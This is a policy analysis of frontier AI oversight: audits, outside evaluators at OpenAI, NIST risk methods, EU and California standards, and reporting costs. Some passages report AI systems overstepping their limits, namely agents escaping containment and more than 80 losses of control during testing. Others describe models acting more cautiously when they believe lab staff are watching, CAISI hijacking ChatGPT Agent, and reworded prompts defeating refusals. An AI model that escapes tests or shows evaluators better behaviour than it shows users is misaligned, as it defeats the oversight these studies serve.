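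| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and "aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

There is no penalty for missing either date. A company can meet the December date just by hiring an auditor. If it signs the contract on 31 December, the auditor will have a month before the board's review, which is probably too short for a thorough audit. The first reviews may therefore rely mostly on the companies' own teams.

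The auditor's task is also fairly limited. Checking that controls work "as intended" does not establish whether they are sufficient. If a company designs its monitoring to review only 1% of its agents' actions, and it does so, the control works as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish the findings or give them to the government. Officials who want to know whether an incident report was complete would have to ask the company for the audit as well.

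Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits starting in 2028. Auditors hired under the Accord could start about a year earlier, though a company could stop using them at any time. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to hire any. Some of the federal bills would also require outside verification.

Compulsory annual audits continue after public attention has moved on, and they let an auditor check whether a company fixed the previous year's problems. But a company may release several models between audits, and if it weakens its monitoring a week after one audit, the next could be more than eleven months away. Requiring companies to tell the auditor about major changes between audits would help.

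### Auditing a vague promise

An audit showing that a company kept its promises reveals little if the promises were vague. California's approach depends heavily on companies' promises. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a system in which the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their claims.

The most detailed grading of these promises is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI. It covers the frameworks that 12 companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The study scores each company from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Firm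 commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards can only partly explain the low scores.

The promise to "aim to share" information with governments earned half marks under external transparency, which is part of the governance score. Governance scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic, with a median of 20%. They also cover boards, internal audits and company culture, so they are only a rough guide to how much a company would tell a government. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

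The researchers graded only what companies wrote, so a careful company could score badly because its document was short, and a careless one could score well because its document was well written. The researchers note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results, although xAI's framework promised to share such results. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

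In February 2026, Anthropic released the third version of its policy, replacing the one SaferAI had graded. The new version relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports, which give an auditor more to examine. But Semafor reported that it also dropped a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under SaferAI's method, the roadmaps and reports might raise Anthropic's score, while dropping the promise would probably lower it.

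The law has arguably changed more than the companies' safety frameworks have. A large developer that breaks its own framework now risks a fine under California's SB 53, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments but also to commit to less. To stop companies from avoiding fines through vague wording, California would have to set some minimum content for the frameworks.

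### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Evaluators who work inside a company can watch it build and test a model instead of waiting for a report. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

On 16 November, the day California sued OpenAI, the company signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase of this work. The details of the four projects come from OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by thezvi.

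| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it will see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, including unreleased ones; relevant training data; test results; monitoring systems; some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour | Saved versions of the model from that run, records of its training and tests, and monitoring records |
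| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to find and fix faults | Model internals, which its researchers analyse with Goodfire's own software |

Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's first project lasts six weeks, and both sides intend to follow it in early 2027 with a second, which would last about eight weeks and have broader access.

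Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If information is removed, Apollo can explain how that affects what readers can judge. This helps, but readers might still have to take an important conclusion on trust.

The rules on conversations are stricter. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer says a team skipped a safety test, but no document shows this and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm some information and that this limits Apollo's conclusions. Conversations may be the best way to find what is missing from the records, so this rule could keep some of the most serious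 omissions out of the report.

Transluce can't publish its results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work.

According to the newsletter, the projects are welcome and OpenAI chose credible partners, but the projects fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators will not have access to the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour and asked to study internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

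The three researchers OpenAI fired make the same criticism. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week he saw auditors negotiating with the company for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, since Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI is offering evaluators what it calls "deep access". OpenAI says evaluators will see some of the same internal resources as its researchers, depending on the project's needs, and that it worked out the rules with the evaluators to balance access against security and confidentiality. It calls this a first phase, with more projects to follow, and says the work supports its commitments under the Accord.

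Security is a good reason to stop visitors from copying a model's weights, but a weaker reason to keep them from reading a list of incidents, which OpenAI could show them on a company computer. The critics are right that the agreements do not meet the September pledge, although a pilot can still be worth running. The lack of any project on incidents is particularly unfortunate, because OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 losses of control and the state says it cannot get the details. Granting METR's request would have let someone outside the company examine at least some of these incidents.

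Broader access would make evaluators less independent of the companies they assess. Chiodo warns that evaluators who have a desk at the company and join staff for Friday drinks find it harder to criticise people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Money can also make evaluators less willing to criticise a company. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire turned down. An evaluator that hopes for a second, broader project also has a reason not to upset the company during the first.

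Rotating evaluators would reduce this risk. American law already requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to change after five years, and evaluators who work alongside a company's staff every day should probably change much sooner. Governments could also choose the evaluators or receive their reports directly, so that a company could not easily replace an evaluator who criticizes it.

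### Tests that the developer doesn't run

Independent tests are the best check for mismeasurement because they produce new evidence instead of reviewing the company's. In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an attacker could, in some circumstances, have taken control of the computer session and impersonated the user on other sites. OpenAI had done its own security testing, so this looks like an honest failure to find the weaknesses.

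CAISI nearly made the same mistake, because its team at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the weaknesses useless to an attacker. After further analysis, the team combined the weaknesses with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. If CAISI had stopped earlier, its report and the company's would both have wrongly reassured officials.

Evaluation methods also go out of date. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A test made up only of questions can badly underestimate a model that can also run programs and use websites. If the developer and the outside tester both use the same outdated method, comparing their results won't reveal the error.

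In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models behaved differently depending on who they believed they were talking to, even when the task was the same. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for AI laboratory employees. An evaluator using a company account might therefore see safer behaviour than a criminal would. The effect is harder to spot in newer models because they no longer mention in their written reasoning that they recognised the person, as older models sometimes did.

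Chiodo proposes sampling what models do when no check is expected. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of past use don't help anticipate new problems. Testers can at least repeat important tasks under several identities, including an ordinary customer's.

If an outside tester gets 31 of 40 on a test for which the company reported 12, officials know that something is wrong but not whether the company lied, left out a result or tested badly. They should ask for the company's full list of tests before accusing anyone. If the list includes a run that scored near 31, the company left out a result. If it includes only the run that scored 12, and the logs and staff confirm this, the problem is probably poor testing, which calls for better testers more than a fine.

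## Turning findings into risk assessments and standards

Suppose officials have established that a developer's model can complete 31 of 40 hacking tasks. They still don't know how much harm it could do, because that depends on who gets hold of it, what those people could already do without it, and how well their targets are defended. To get from the score to a decision about what to require of the developer, officials have to make several judgements, and an error in an early one affects all the later ones.

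### From a test result to a safeguard

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft also known as NIST AI 800-1, is the most detailed American guide to these judgements and has an appendix on cyberattacks. Its method applies to a finding such as UK AISI's in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The sums of money and the estimates in this example are invented.

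Officials start with what NIST calls a threat profile, which describes an attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker has to complete, which of those the model would help with, and the resulting harm. Nobody can list every hacker, so NIST suggests grouping them by motive and sophistication. Here officials might choose ransomware gangs that attack small companies, since UK AISI's network had no active defenders and the result is weak evidence about well-protected targets. A gang with thousands of possible victims can tolerate failing seven times in ten. Spies with one chance at a closely watched network would need a far more reliable model, so the same result is much less worrying for that profile.

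For common crimes, NIST suggests estimating what these crimes cost now and then asking how the model would increase that cost. The model could let each gang attempt more attacks (automation), make more attacks succeed (attainment), or let more people carry them out (accessibility). In NIST's example of automation, a model takes over a task that uses 20% of attackers' time, so they can do the same work in 80% of the time and attempt 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many attacks.

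Suppose ransomware costs small companies in one country $400 million a year, and experts give low, middle and high estimates of each effect.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per gang | × 1.25 | × 1.5 | × 2 |
| Share of attacks that succeed | × 1 | × 1.1 | × 1.3 |
| Number of gangs | × 1 | × 1.2 | × 1.5 |
| Total harm | × 1.25 | × 1.98 | × 3.9 |
| Extra harm per year | $100 million | $392 million | $1,160 million |

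The high estimate of each effect is at most 60% above the low one, but the high estimate of the extra harm is nearly twelve times the low one. The extremes are less likely than the middle, because all three estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. NIST also warns that the effects may not simply multiply, because extra targets may be harder to break into than a gang's usual ones, or cheap attacks may attract new criminals.

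Rare disasters need a different calculation. NIST notes that several of the costliest cyberattacks in history were worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves. If a worm would cause $10 billion in damage and the model raises the yearly chance of one from 2% to 3%, expected harm rises by $100 million a year. Experts can rarely tell a 2% chance from a 3% one, so officials should trust this figure less than the ransomware estimate.

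NIST counts only marginal risk, the harm that a model adds to what attackers could do with existing tools. This is fair to a developer whose model only matches a rival's, but it could let the danger build up. If five successive models each add 20%, total harm rises to about two and a half times its original level, though every developer could truthfully call its own contribution modest. Officials could avoid this by also comparing each model with the tools available in a fixed baseline year.

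Next, officials have to decide how much extra harm to tolerate. If the limit is $50 million a year, and harm falls in proportion to the misuse that safeguards block, the safeguards have to block 50% of misuse on the low estimate, 87% on the middle one and 96% on the high one. More testing could narrow this range, but it can't determine how much harm is acceptable. NIST leaves each organisation to decide that, taking account of its legal duties. That may suit company guidance, but a binding limit should come from somebody accountable to the public, because the public bears most of the harm.

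The developer might then train the model to refuse to help with attacks, block suspicious requests, or restrict the strongest version to vetted security staff. To test these safeguards, NIST recommends an independent red team with relevant skills, a clear goal, an incentive to succeed and at least as much information as a real attacker would have. If the team makes 74 attempts and none succeeds, officials can be about 95% confident that the safeguards stop at least 96% of such attempts. If it makes 22 and none succeeds, they can have the same confidence that the safeguards stop at least 87%.

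That calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but attackers share what works. NIST warns that models trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply if somebody rewords them. If one trick spreads online, a safeguard that stopped 96% of attempts might stop very few within days. A better requirement would specify how many hours experts must need to find a reusable trick, and how quickly the developer must then fix the weakness.

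### Guidelines, standards, rules and company policies

Officials might settle on a requirement that safeguards withstand 200 hours of expert attack. The consequences for a developer that ignores the requirement depend on the kind of document that contains it.

| Kind | Who writes it | If a developer ignores it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | Usually a public body | No direct penalty | NIST AI 800-1 |
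| Standard | A standards body, regulator or industry group | Depends on whether a law, contract or certificate relies on it | Harmonised European standards |
| Statutory rule | A legislature, or an agency it has empowered | A legal penalty | SB 53's 15-day deadline for incident reports |
| Company policy | The developer | Up to the company, unless a law makes the policy binding | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |

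Unlike a guideline, which can advise a developer to "consider" consulting experts, a standard has to be precise enough for an outsider to judge whether the developer met it. NIST AI 800-1 is a guideline by that test, since it says that its practices may not suit every situation and that others may work as well.

Company policies and voluntary guidelines can carry more legal weight than they were written to have. SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own policy. Courts may also look to voluntary guidelines when they decide whether a company was negligent. The National Law Review expects the federal incident practices of October 2026 to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, although the document says it is not legal guidance. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* makes a similar prediction about NIST's draft profile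 on AI and cybersecurity. If an AI agent damaged a company's network, for example, the company could argue that the developer skipped precautions the government had recommended.

### Principles first and rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares general principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and can encourage companies to comply as a formality. Principles adapt better, but companies have to guess what they mean, and regulators spend more on enforcing them.

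The paper recommends starting mainly with principles while regulators and outside experts watch closely how developers apply them. Governments should urgently build up their own expertise in the meantime, and requirements should probably become more specific over time. This advice rests on seven assumptions:

- the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly
- many safety practices are new
- developers are best placed to improve those practices
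- developers' incentives don't match the public interest
- regulators have limited expertise and information
- regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules
- developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

The authors say a more rules-heavy approach may be better if these assumptions don't hold. The first two assumptions are already weaker for one problem, keeping agents contained during tests. Since the summer of 2026, officials have known several ways containment fails, and they could reasonably write a rule that no hacking test may run on a machine with an unmonitored internet connection.

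The sixth assumption is doubtful in the United States. Judging whether each of six companies has met a broad principle takes many skilled staff, perhaps more than checking a specific rule, and CAISI has few. Without close oversight, each company in practice decides for itself what the principle requires.

Schuett and colleagues accept that some requirements could be rules from the start, and reporting duties are good candidates. Requiring companies to report a run's training compute or the date of an incident doesn't affect how they build models, and officials can drop a useless question the next quarter, whereas a rule that prescribes a particular safeguard may commit the whole industry to a bad one. Officials also need every company to answer in the same form, which a general duty to be transparent won't achieve. Without comparable answers, they would have little basis for writing more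 specific safety rules later.

### American guidance

In 2024, BIS said that its quarterly reports would help ensure that models met strict standards for safety and reliability and could withstand cyberattacks. But the draft regulation covered only the collection of information and gave no agency the job of turning it into standards. BIS never issued a final rule, so nobody found out whether the reports would have been useful for setting standards.

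NIST AI 800-1 came closer to connecting findings with safeguards. Its seven objectives range from identifying risks before training to disclosing how the developer managed them, and it lists documents that a developer could produce at each stage. However, the second draft, from January 2025, cited President Biden's AI order as one of its bases, and President Trump revoked that order within days. NIST could have continued, because the draft also cited an act of Congress. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records no step after comments closed on 15 March 2025. A March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still called the guide a draft, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

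The October incident practices were produced more quickly, in about 15 months. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces them to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to include AI in its guidance on incident response. NIST held a workshop in May 2026, and an industry consortium's group on AI agents commented on the text. CAISI also drew on its experience of testing frontier models securely.

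The practices concentrate on training and testing, so they only partly meet the need for guidance on monitoring AI systems after release. NIST (2026) reviewed this monitoring through three workshops and a literature search, and found repeated calls for guidance on methods such as incident monitoring.

CAISI's findings can also lead to a fix without any standard. NIST says the testing agreements support "voluntary product improvements", as when OpenAI learned of the weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent. Telling a developer directly is much faster than writing guidance, but a rival whose product has the same flaw may never hear about it.

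### Europe's route from code to standard

EU law sets out a clearer sequence. The AI Act sets broad duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. Until formal standards exist, providers may rely on the code of practice to show that they fulfil these duties. The Commission can ask the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to draft those standards. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that meets the standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. A provider that uses neither the code nor a standard must show compliance in another way.

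This is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommend, but the last step is slow. The Commission first requested AI standards in 2023, for high-risk uses such as hiring. The drafting committees missed their 2025 deadline, and the shortage of finished standards was a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Formal standards for frontier models appear to be further from completion, so providers may depend on the code for years.

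The EU has a good way to update one requirement without passing a new law. The Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when technology changes. The Commission could raise the threshold if providers' documents showed that many unremarkable models were above it. But the Commission sent its first binding requests for information only in August 2026, so it has had little time to learn from the answers.

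### California's plan to learn from its own law

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) currently sets no safety standards of its own. It requires a large developer to describe how its safety framework incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. A developer could cite NIST's unfinished draft and explain why its own approach differs. The developer must also review the framework every year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). SB 53 states that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

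Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends this restraint. It argues that the field has no agreed standards on dangerous behaviour, so the law should first produce the information legislators need to write better ones. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This weakens the case for restraint, because if nobody checks companies' reports, the next law may be based on whatever they chose to disclose.

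SB 53 has two main provisions for learning from experience, both starting in January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual, anonymised summary of the incidents reported to it. The California Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", considering international standards and federal law among other things. The legislature would still have to pass any changes. The first incident summary may include few incidents, since the best-known ones of 2026 mostly fell outside the law's definition of an incident.

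In a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and their colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench a bad policy if they act early, but they leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime, following the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). But Singer and colleagues find that California still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. They also say the state needs stronger means of evaluating models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

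Eight days later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposed going much further, with the state setting baseline standards itself and companies undergoing independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Two recently signed laws could help with this testing. SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

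The governor's announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests. Companies and victims had already made many of these public, so it is hard to tell whether confidential reports under SB 53 contributed anything. The law may have helped more by giving California a framework to amend than by supplying evidence.

### Standards under the White House Accord

The companies that signed the White House Accord have until 31 January 2027 to put "minimum internal standards" in place for their controls. Despite the name, these look like company policies. Neither the Accord nor the December statement reported by CNA specifies what they must contain or requires them to be the same at every company. An auditor hired by the December deadline may also start work a month before these standards are in place.

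The companies could still agree on a common minimum standard at the regular meetings they promised to hold. The standard would be most useful on matters they all have recent experience with, such as how to isolate test machines and how often to read agents' logs.

The study that the Super Intelligence Force commissioned from the president's science advisers could supply some of what these standards lack, such as a description of likely attackers and an estimate of current harm. But even if the advisers meet the task force's February deadline, the companies will already have chosen their minimum standards.

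In a Wall Street Journal interview relayed by El Cronista, Jay Clayton held up finance as an example to follow, saying that regulators such as the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had worked out risk models with the industry. He can draw both a useful method and a warning from the history of those models.

The method is to check predictions against results. Under international rules agreed in 1996, large banks could use their own models to estimate a daily trading loss that they should exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors compared the estimates with about 250 days of actual trading, in which losses should exceed a good model's estimate two or three times. If that happened ten or more times, supervisors presumed the model was faulty and required the bank to hold more capital, so a bank that understated its risks could expect a higher capital requirement within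 about a year.

There have been too few AI catastrophes to check forecasts of them that way. Losses of control during testing are common enough, since OpenAI alone has acknowledged more than 80. A developer could predict how often its agents will exceed their limits per 100,000 test runs, and an auditor could count how often they did. If the prediction was far off, the developer would have to tighten its controls before running more tests. This would be a better use of Clayton's comparison than asking companies to describe their risks in general terms.

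In 2004, the SEC, which Clayton later led, let the five largest American investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed, in return for accepting voluntary supervision. By late September 2008, one was bankrupt, two had agreed to sell themselves to larger banks, and the other two had moved under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The SEC's chairman ended the programme and said voluntary regulation did not work. People still dispute how much the 2004 change contributed to the collapse. Even so, regulators who develop models with an industry need the power to reject bad ones. The task force has no such power over AI developers, and El Cronista reported that Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation.

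### RAND's four models

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, considers how to get developers to protect their models from theft, misuse and tampering. It examines seven American security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The regimes worked less well when the institution in charge, the security requirements, the compliance checks or the enforcement was weak. The report proposes three compliance regimes and a fourth option that relies on voluntary cooperation.

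| Model | Who would run it | Why companies would comply | Security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new body in the Commerce Department, created by Congress | Penalties, or an order to suspend operations | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | The General Services Administration, which buys for the government | They could lose federal business | Medium | Medium |
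| Industry certification | A consortium | They could lose the certificate, publicly | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | Market pressure | Low | Low |

The authors based the ratings on judgement rather than measurement. They say the choice depends mainly on how dangerous frontier AI is and whether market incentives are enough. They think only the first model offers strong protection against attacks by foreign governments.

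The Accord combines self-regulation with an outside audit of the kind RAND expects in a certification scheme. It is weak by RAND's four tests because it lacks detailed requirements and penalties, and the task force overseeing it may dissolve in February. The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, would be close to the first model.

Authorisation for federal use deserves more attention than Washington has given it. RAND would base it on procurement policy, which the administration can change without Congress. Developers that want government contracts would have a financial reason to meet the standard, but it would not apply to companies that do no business with the government. RAND adds that strict standards could drive some developers away, so authorisation could raise security at several large companies but couldn't guarantee a minimum for all of them.

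### Does better data produce better standards?

Medicine provides good evidence that incident reports can change a requirement. In the 1990s, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, began reviewing deaths and serious injuries caused by errors. In February 1998 it warned hospitals about ten deaths involving potassium chloride, including eight in which staff had given patients the concentrated drug directly. The commission advised hospitals to remove the concentrate from wards, and in 2003 it made this one of its safety goals for accredited hospitals.

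This took five years, even though it was easier than most AI cases. The same mistake kept happening, the remedy was simple, and the body that received the reports could also change the requirement.

Good information can also go unused. In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and nobody was hurt. Engineers at the company that designed it warned internally that operators at similar plants needed clearer instructions, but the company didn't send new instructions in time. Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse incident, much the same sequence led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Another report would not have helped much, because the engineers already understood the danger and nobody made sure that the instructions changed.

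For frontier AI, there is no clear public case in which a developer's mandatory report changed a binding requirement. The nearest cases fall short in different ways:

- The October practices appeared after a summer of incidents, but they are voluntary, and work on them began earlier.
- California's November recommendations cite incidents, but are not yet law.
- The AI Kill Switch Act responded to the Hugging Face attack, but it is only a bill.
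- In June 2026, reported weaknesses in Fable's safeguards were followed by binding export controls. These applied to one company for 18 days and left no published test for others to meet.

It is too early to call the theory wrong, because mandatory reporting to California began only in January 2026 and confidential reports may have influenced officials without outsiders knowing. But most of the incidents that have led to proposals so far were public. Legislators can cite a public incident when they argue for a bill, while a confidential report may reach only the office that collects it. This is a reason for collecting agencies to publish what they safely can and send the rest to the people who write standards.

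There is better evidence that laws change company policies. On the day the Illinois House passed its frontier AI bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to align with the requirements of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish such frameworks. That consensus doesn't yet cover how safe a model has to be.

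### Standards written by the companies that supply the data

Developers know which safeguards work and what they cost, so a standard written without them could be impractical. But a company whose safeguards typically withstand 40 hours of expert attack will be tempted to argue for a 30-hour standard, which it could already meet. It can also choose which results to show the drafters, leaving them without evidence that 200 hours is achievable. SB 53 adds to the industry's influence by requiring developers to explain how they use "industry-consensus best practices", which developers themselves largely establish.

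Consultation gives companies influence too, and the people with the most time to comment on a technical draft often work for organisations it would affect. The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and research organisations, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft of NIST AI 800-1. Those changes may well have improved the guide.

Thirteen independent experts drafted the EU's code, with comments from more than 1,000 participants, though model providers also had their own workshops with the drafters. It would be sensible for developers to propose how to measure a safeguard and for a public body to use results from every company to set the score the safeguard must reach. Independence is hard to maintain because the same few people move between developers and public bodies. One contributor to Carnegie's report has since joined California's Office of Emergency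 Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

### Standards that are out of date on arrival

On UK AISI's trend, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that trend continued, the length grew about thirtyfold between NIST's second draft in January 2025 and December 2026. A standard that named particular test tasks in January 2025 would probably be useless by now, because every frontier model would complete them.

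Thresholds can also go out of date by covering too many models. Mondaq cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A duty that legislators wrote for a handful of models would then apply to many more, some of them well behind the frontier.

Standard-writers can put the lasting part of a requirement in the main text and the rest in an annex that expires. The main text might require safeguards to withstand a skilled team using the best publicly available tools at the time. The annex would list the current tasks, tools and number of hours, and would lapse after a year unless renewed. This makes more work for the agency, but an expired annex makes it clear that the numbers need attention.

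### Findings that officials can't publish

An American agency must normally publish a proposal and respond to comments before making a binding rule. In 1973, a federal appeals court objected to rules based on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knew. Withholding data keeps companies from challenging mistakes in it. The law exempts military and foreign affairs functions from this procedure, and export controls have their own exemptions. The government can therefore use a classified test result to stop one model's export, but would struggle to defend a general safety rule based on the same result.

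After the meeting on 3 December, the White House repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries affecting cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", CNA reported. Banks and hospitals have to decide whether to replace their encryption, which is expensive, and the statement gave them a conclusion without the evidence for it. If the assessment changed, officials would have to reveal some of that evidence or ask thousands of organisations to pay for new encryption without seeing any.

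NIST's draft suggests that an organisation can release its method, its data sources and the questions it couldn't answer, even when its risk assessment is too sensitive to publish in full. A government could do the same with a standard by publishing the type of attacker, the required score and the margin of error, while keeping the test tasks secret. Outside experts with security clearances could then check whether the secret results support the public requirement.

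## Weighing the costs of collection

A report takes company staff time to write, even if officials keep it secret and never act on it. The larger drawbacks arise when somebody reacts to a report, for example by holding back a model or stealing the file. Some of these drawbacks are thousands of times larger than others, and a remedy for one can make another worse, but critics of mandatory reporting tend to mention them together.

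| Cost | Who bears it | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Developers, and the officials who read the reports | With every report |
| Delayed release | The developer and its customers | If officials hold a model back, or the company feels obliged to wait |
| Leaked secrets | The developer, and the public if the file describes a dangerous ability | If somebody steals or leaks the file |
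| Political misuse | Companies that officials dislike | If officials use reports to reward or punish |
| Barriers to smaller firms | Start-ups | If the duty reaches them, or large suppliers pass its costs on |
| Less searching for dangers | The public | If a discovery would cost the company more than ignorance |

### Counting paperwork in hours

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a US agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people must first estimate how long they will take to answer. It invites comments and then needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which lasts up to three years and comes with a control number. The government can't penalise anyone for ignoring a form that lacks a valid number. The usual sum is

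burden hours = respondents × reports per year × hours per report

The hours include reading the instructions, finding the information, checking it and sending it.

In its 2024 notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on its AI reports. The bureau counted at most 15 companies above its thresholds but did not estimate the hours for each. The table divides the total among them and assumes that an hour of an engineer's or lawyer's time costs $150 in pay and overheads.

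| Companies reporting | Hours per company each year | Hours per quarterly report | Cost per company each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 333 | 83 | $50,000 |
| 10 | 500 | 125 | $75,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 250 | $150,000 |

The total is $750,000 a year in each case, far less than the roughly $139 million that a single training run at BIS's threshold might cost. Even if BIS had underestimated the hours tenfold, the cost to each of 15 companies would be $500,000 a year, or about 0.4% of the cost of that run.

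The estimate could well have been too low. BIS could send follow-up questions with a seven-day deadline and change its questions as models changed. It also planned to collect the reports under its existing approval for industry surveys, and saw no need to revise that approval's total hours.

Estimates of burden hours also exclude changes a company makes in response to officials' questions. The law firm Steptoe (2024) expected that some companies would review their procedures after receiving BIS's questions, since the answers could influence later policy. If a question about stolen weights prompts a company to spend $5 million on security, the estimate excludes that money. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) considers this effect an advantage and argues that reporting duties push companies to protect and test their models to avoid looking irresponsible.

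### What commenters told BIS

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, told BIS that the agency had not justified quarterly reports and should ask for annual ones. On BIS's figures for 15 companies, dropping three reports out of four would save each company about 250 hours, or $37,500, a year. But each notice covered plans for only the next six months. If companies reported only in January, BIS would not learn of a sixty-day run that began on 1 August until three and a half months after it ended. To close that gap, annual reports would need to cover a full year of plans, which companies might find harder to predict.

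ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) raised a different problem. The technology think tank argued that open-source projects depend on people who work informally, often in different countries, and who could not handle the administrative and legal work of tracking ownership and security. BIS's threshold avoids most of this problem, because a volunteer who adapts a published model with 10^22 operations is ten thousand times below it. But a large company that publishes its model's weights would have had difficulty telling BIS who possessed them, since anyone might after publication.

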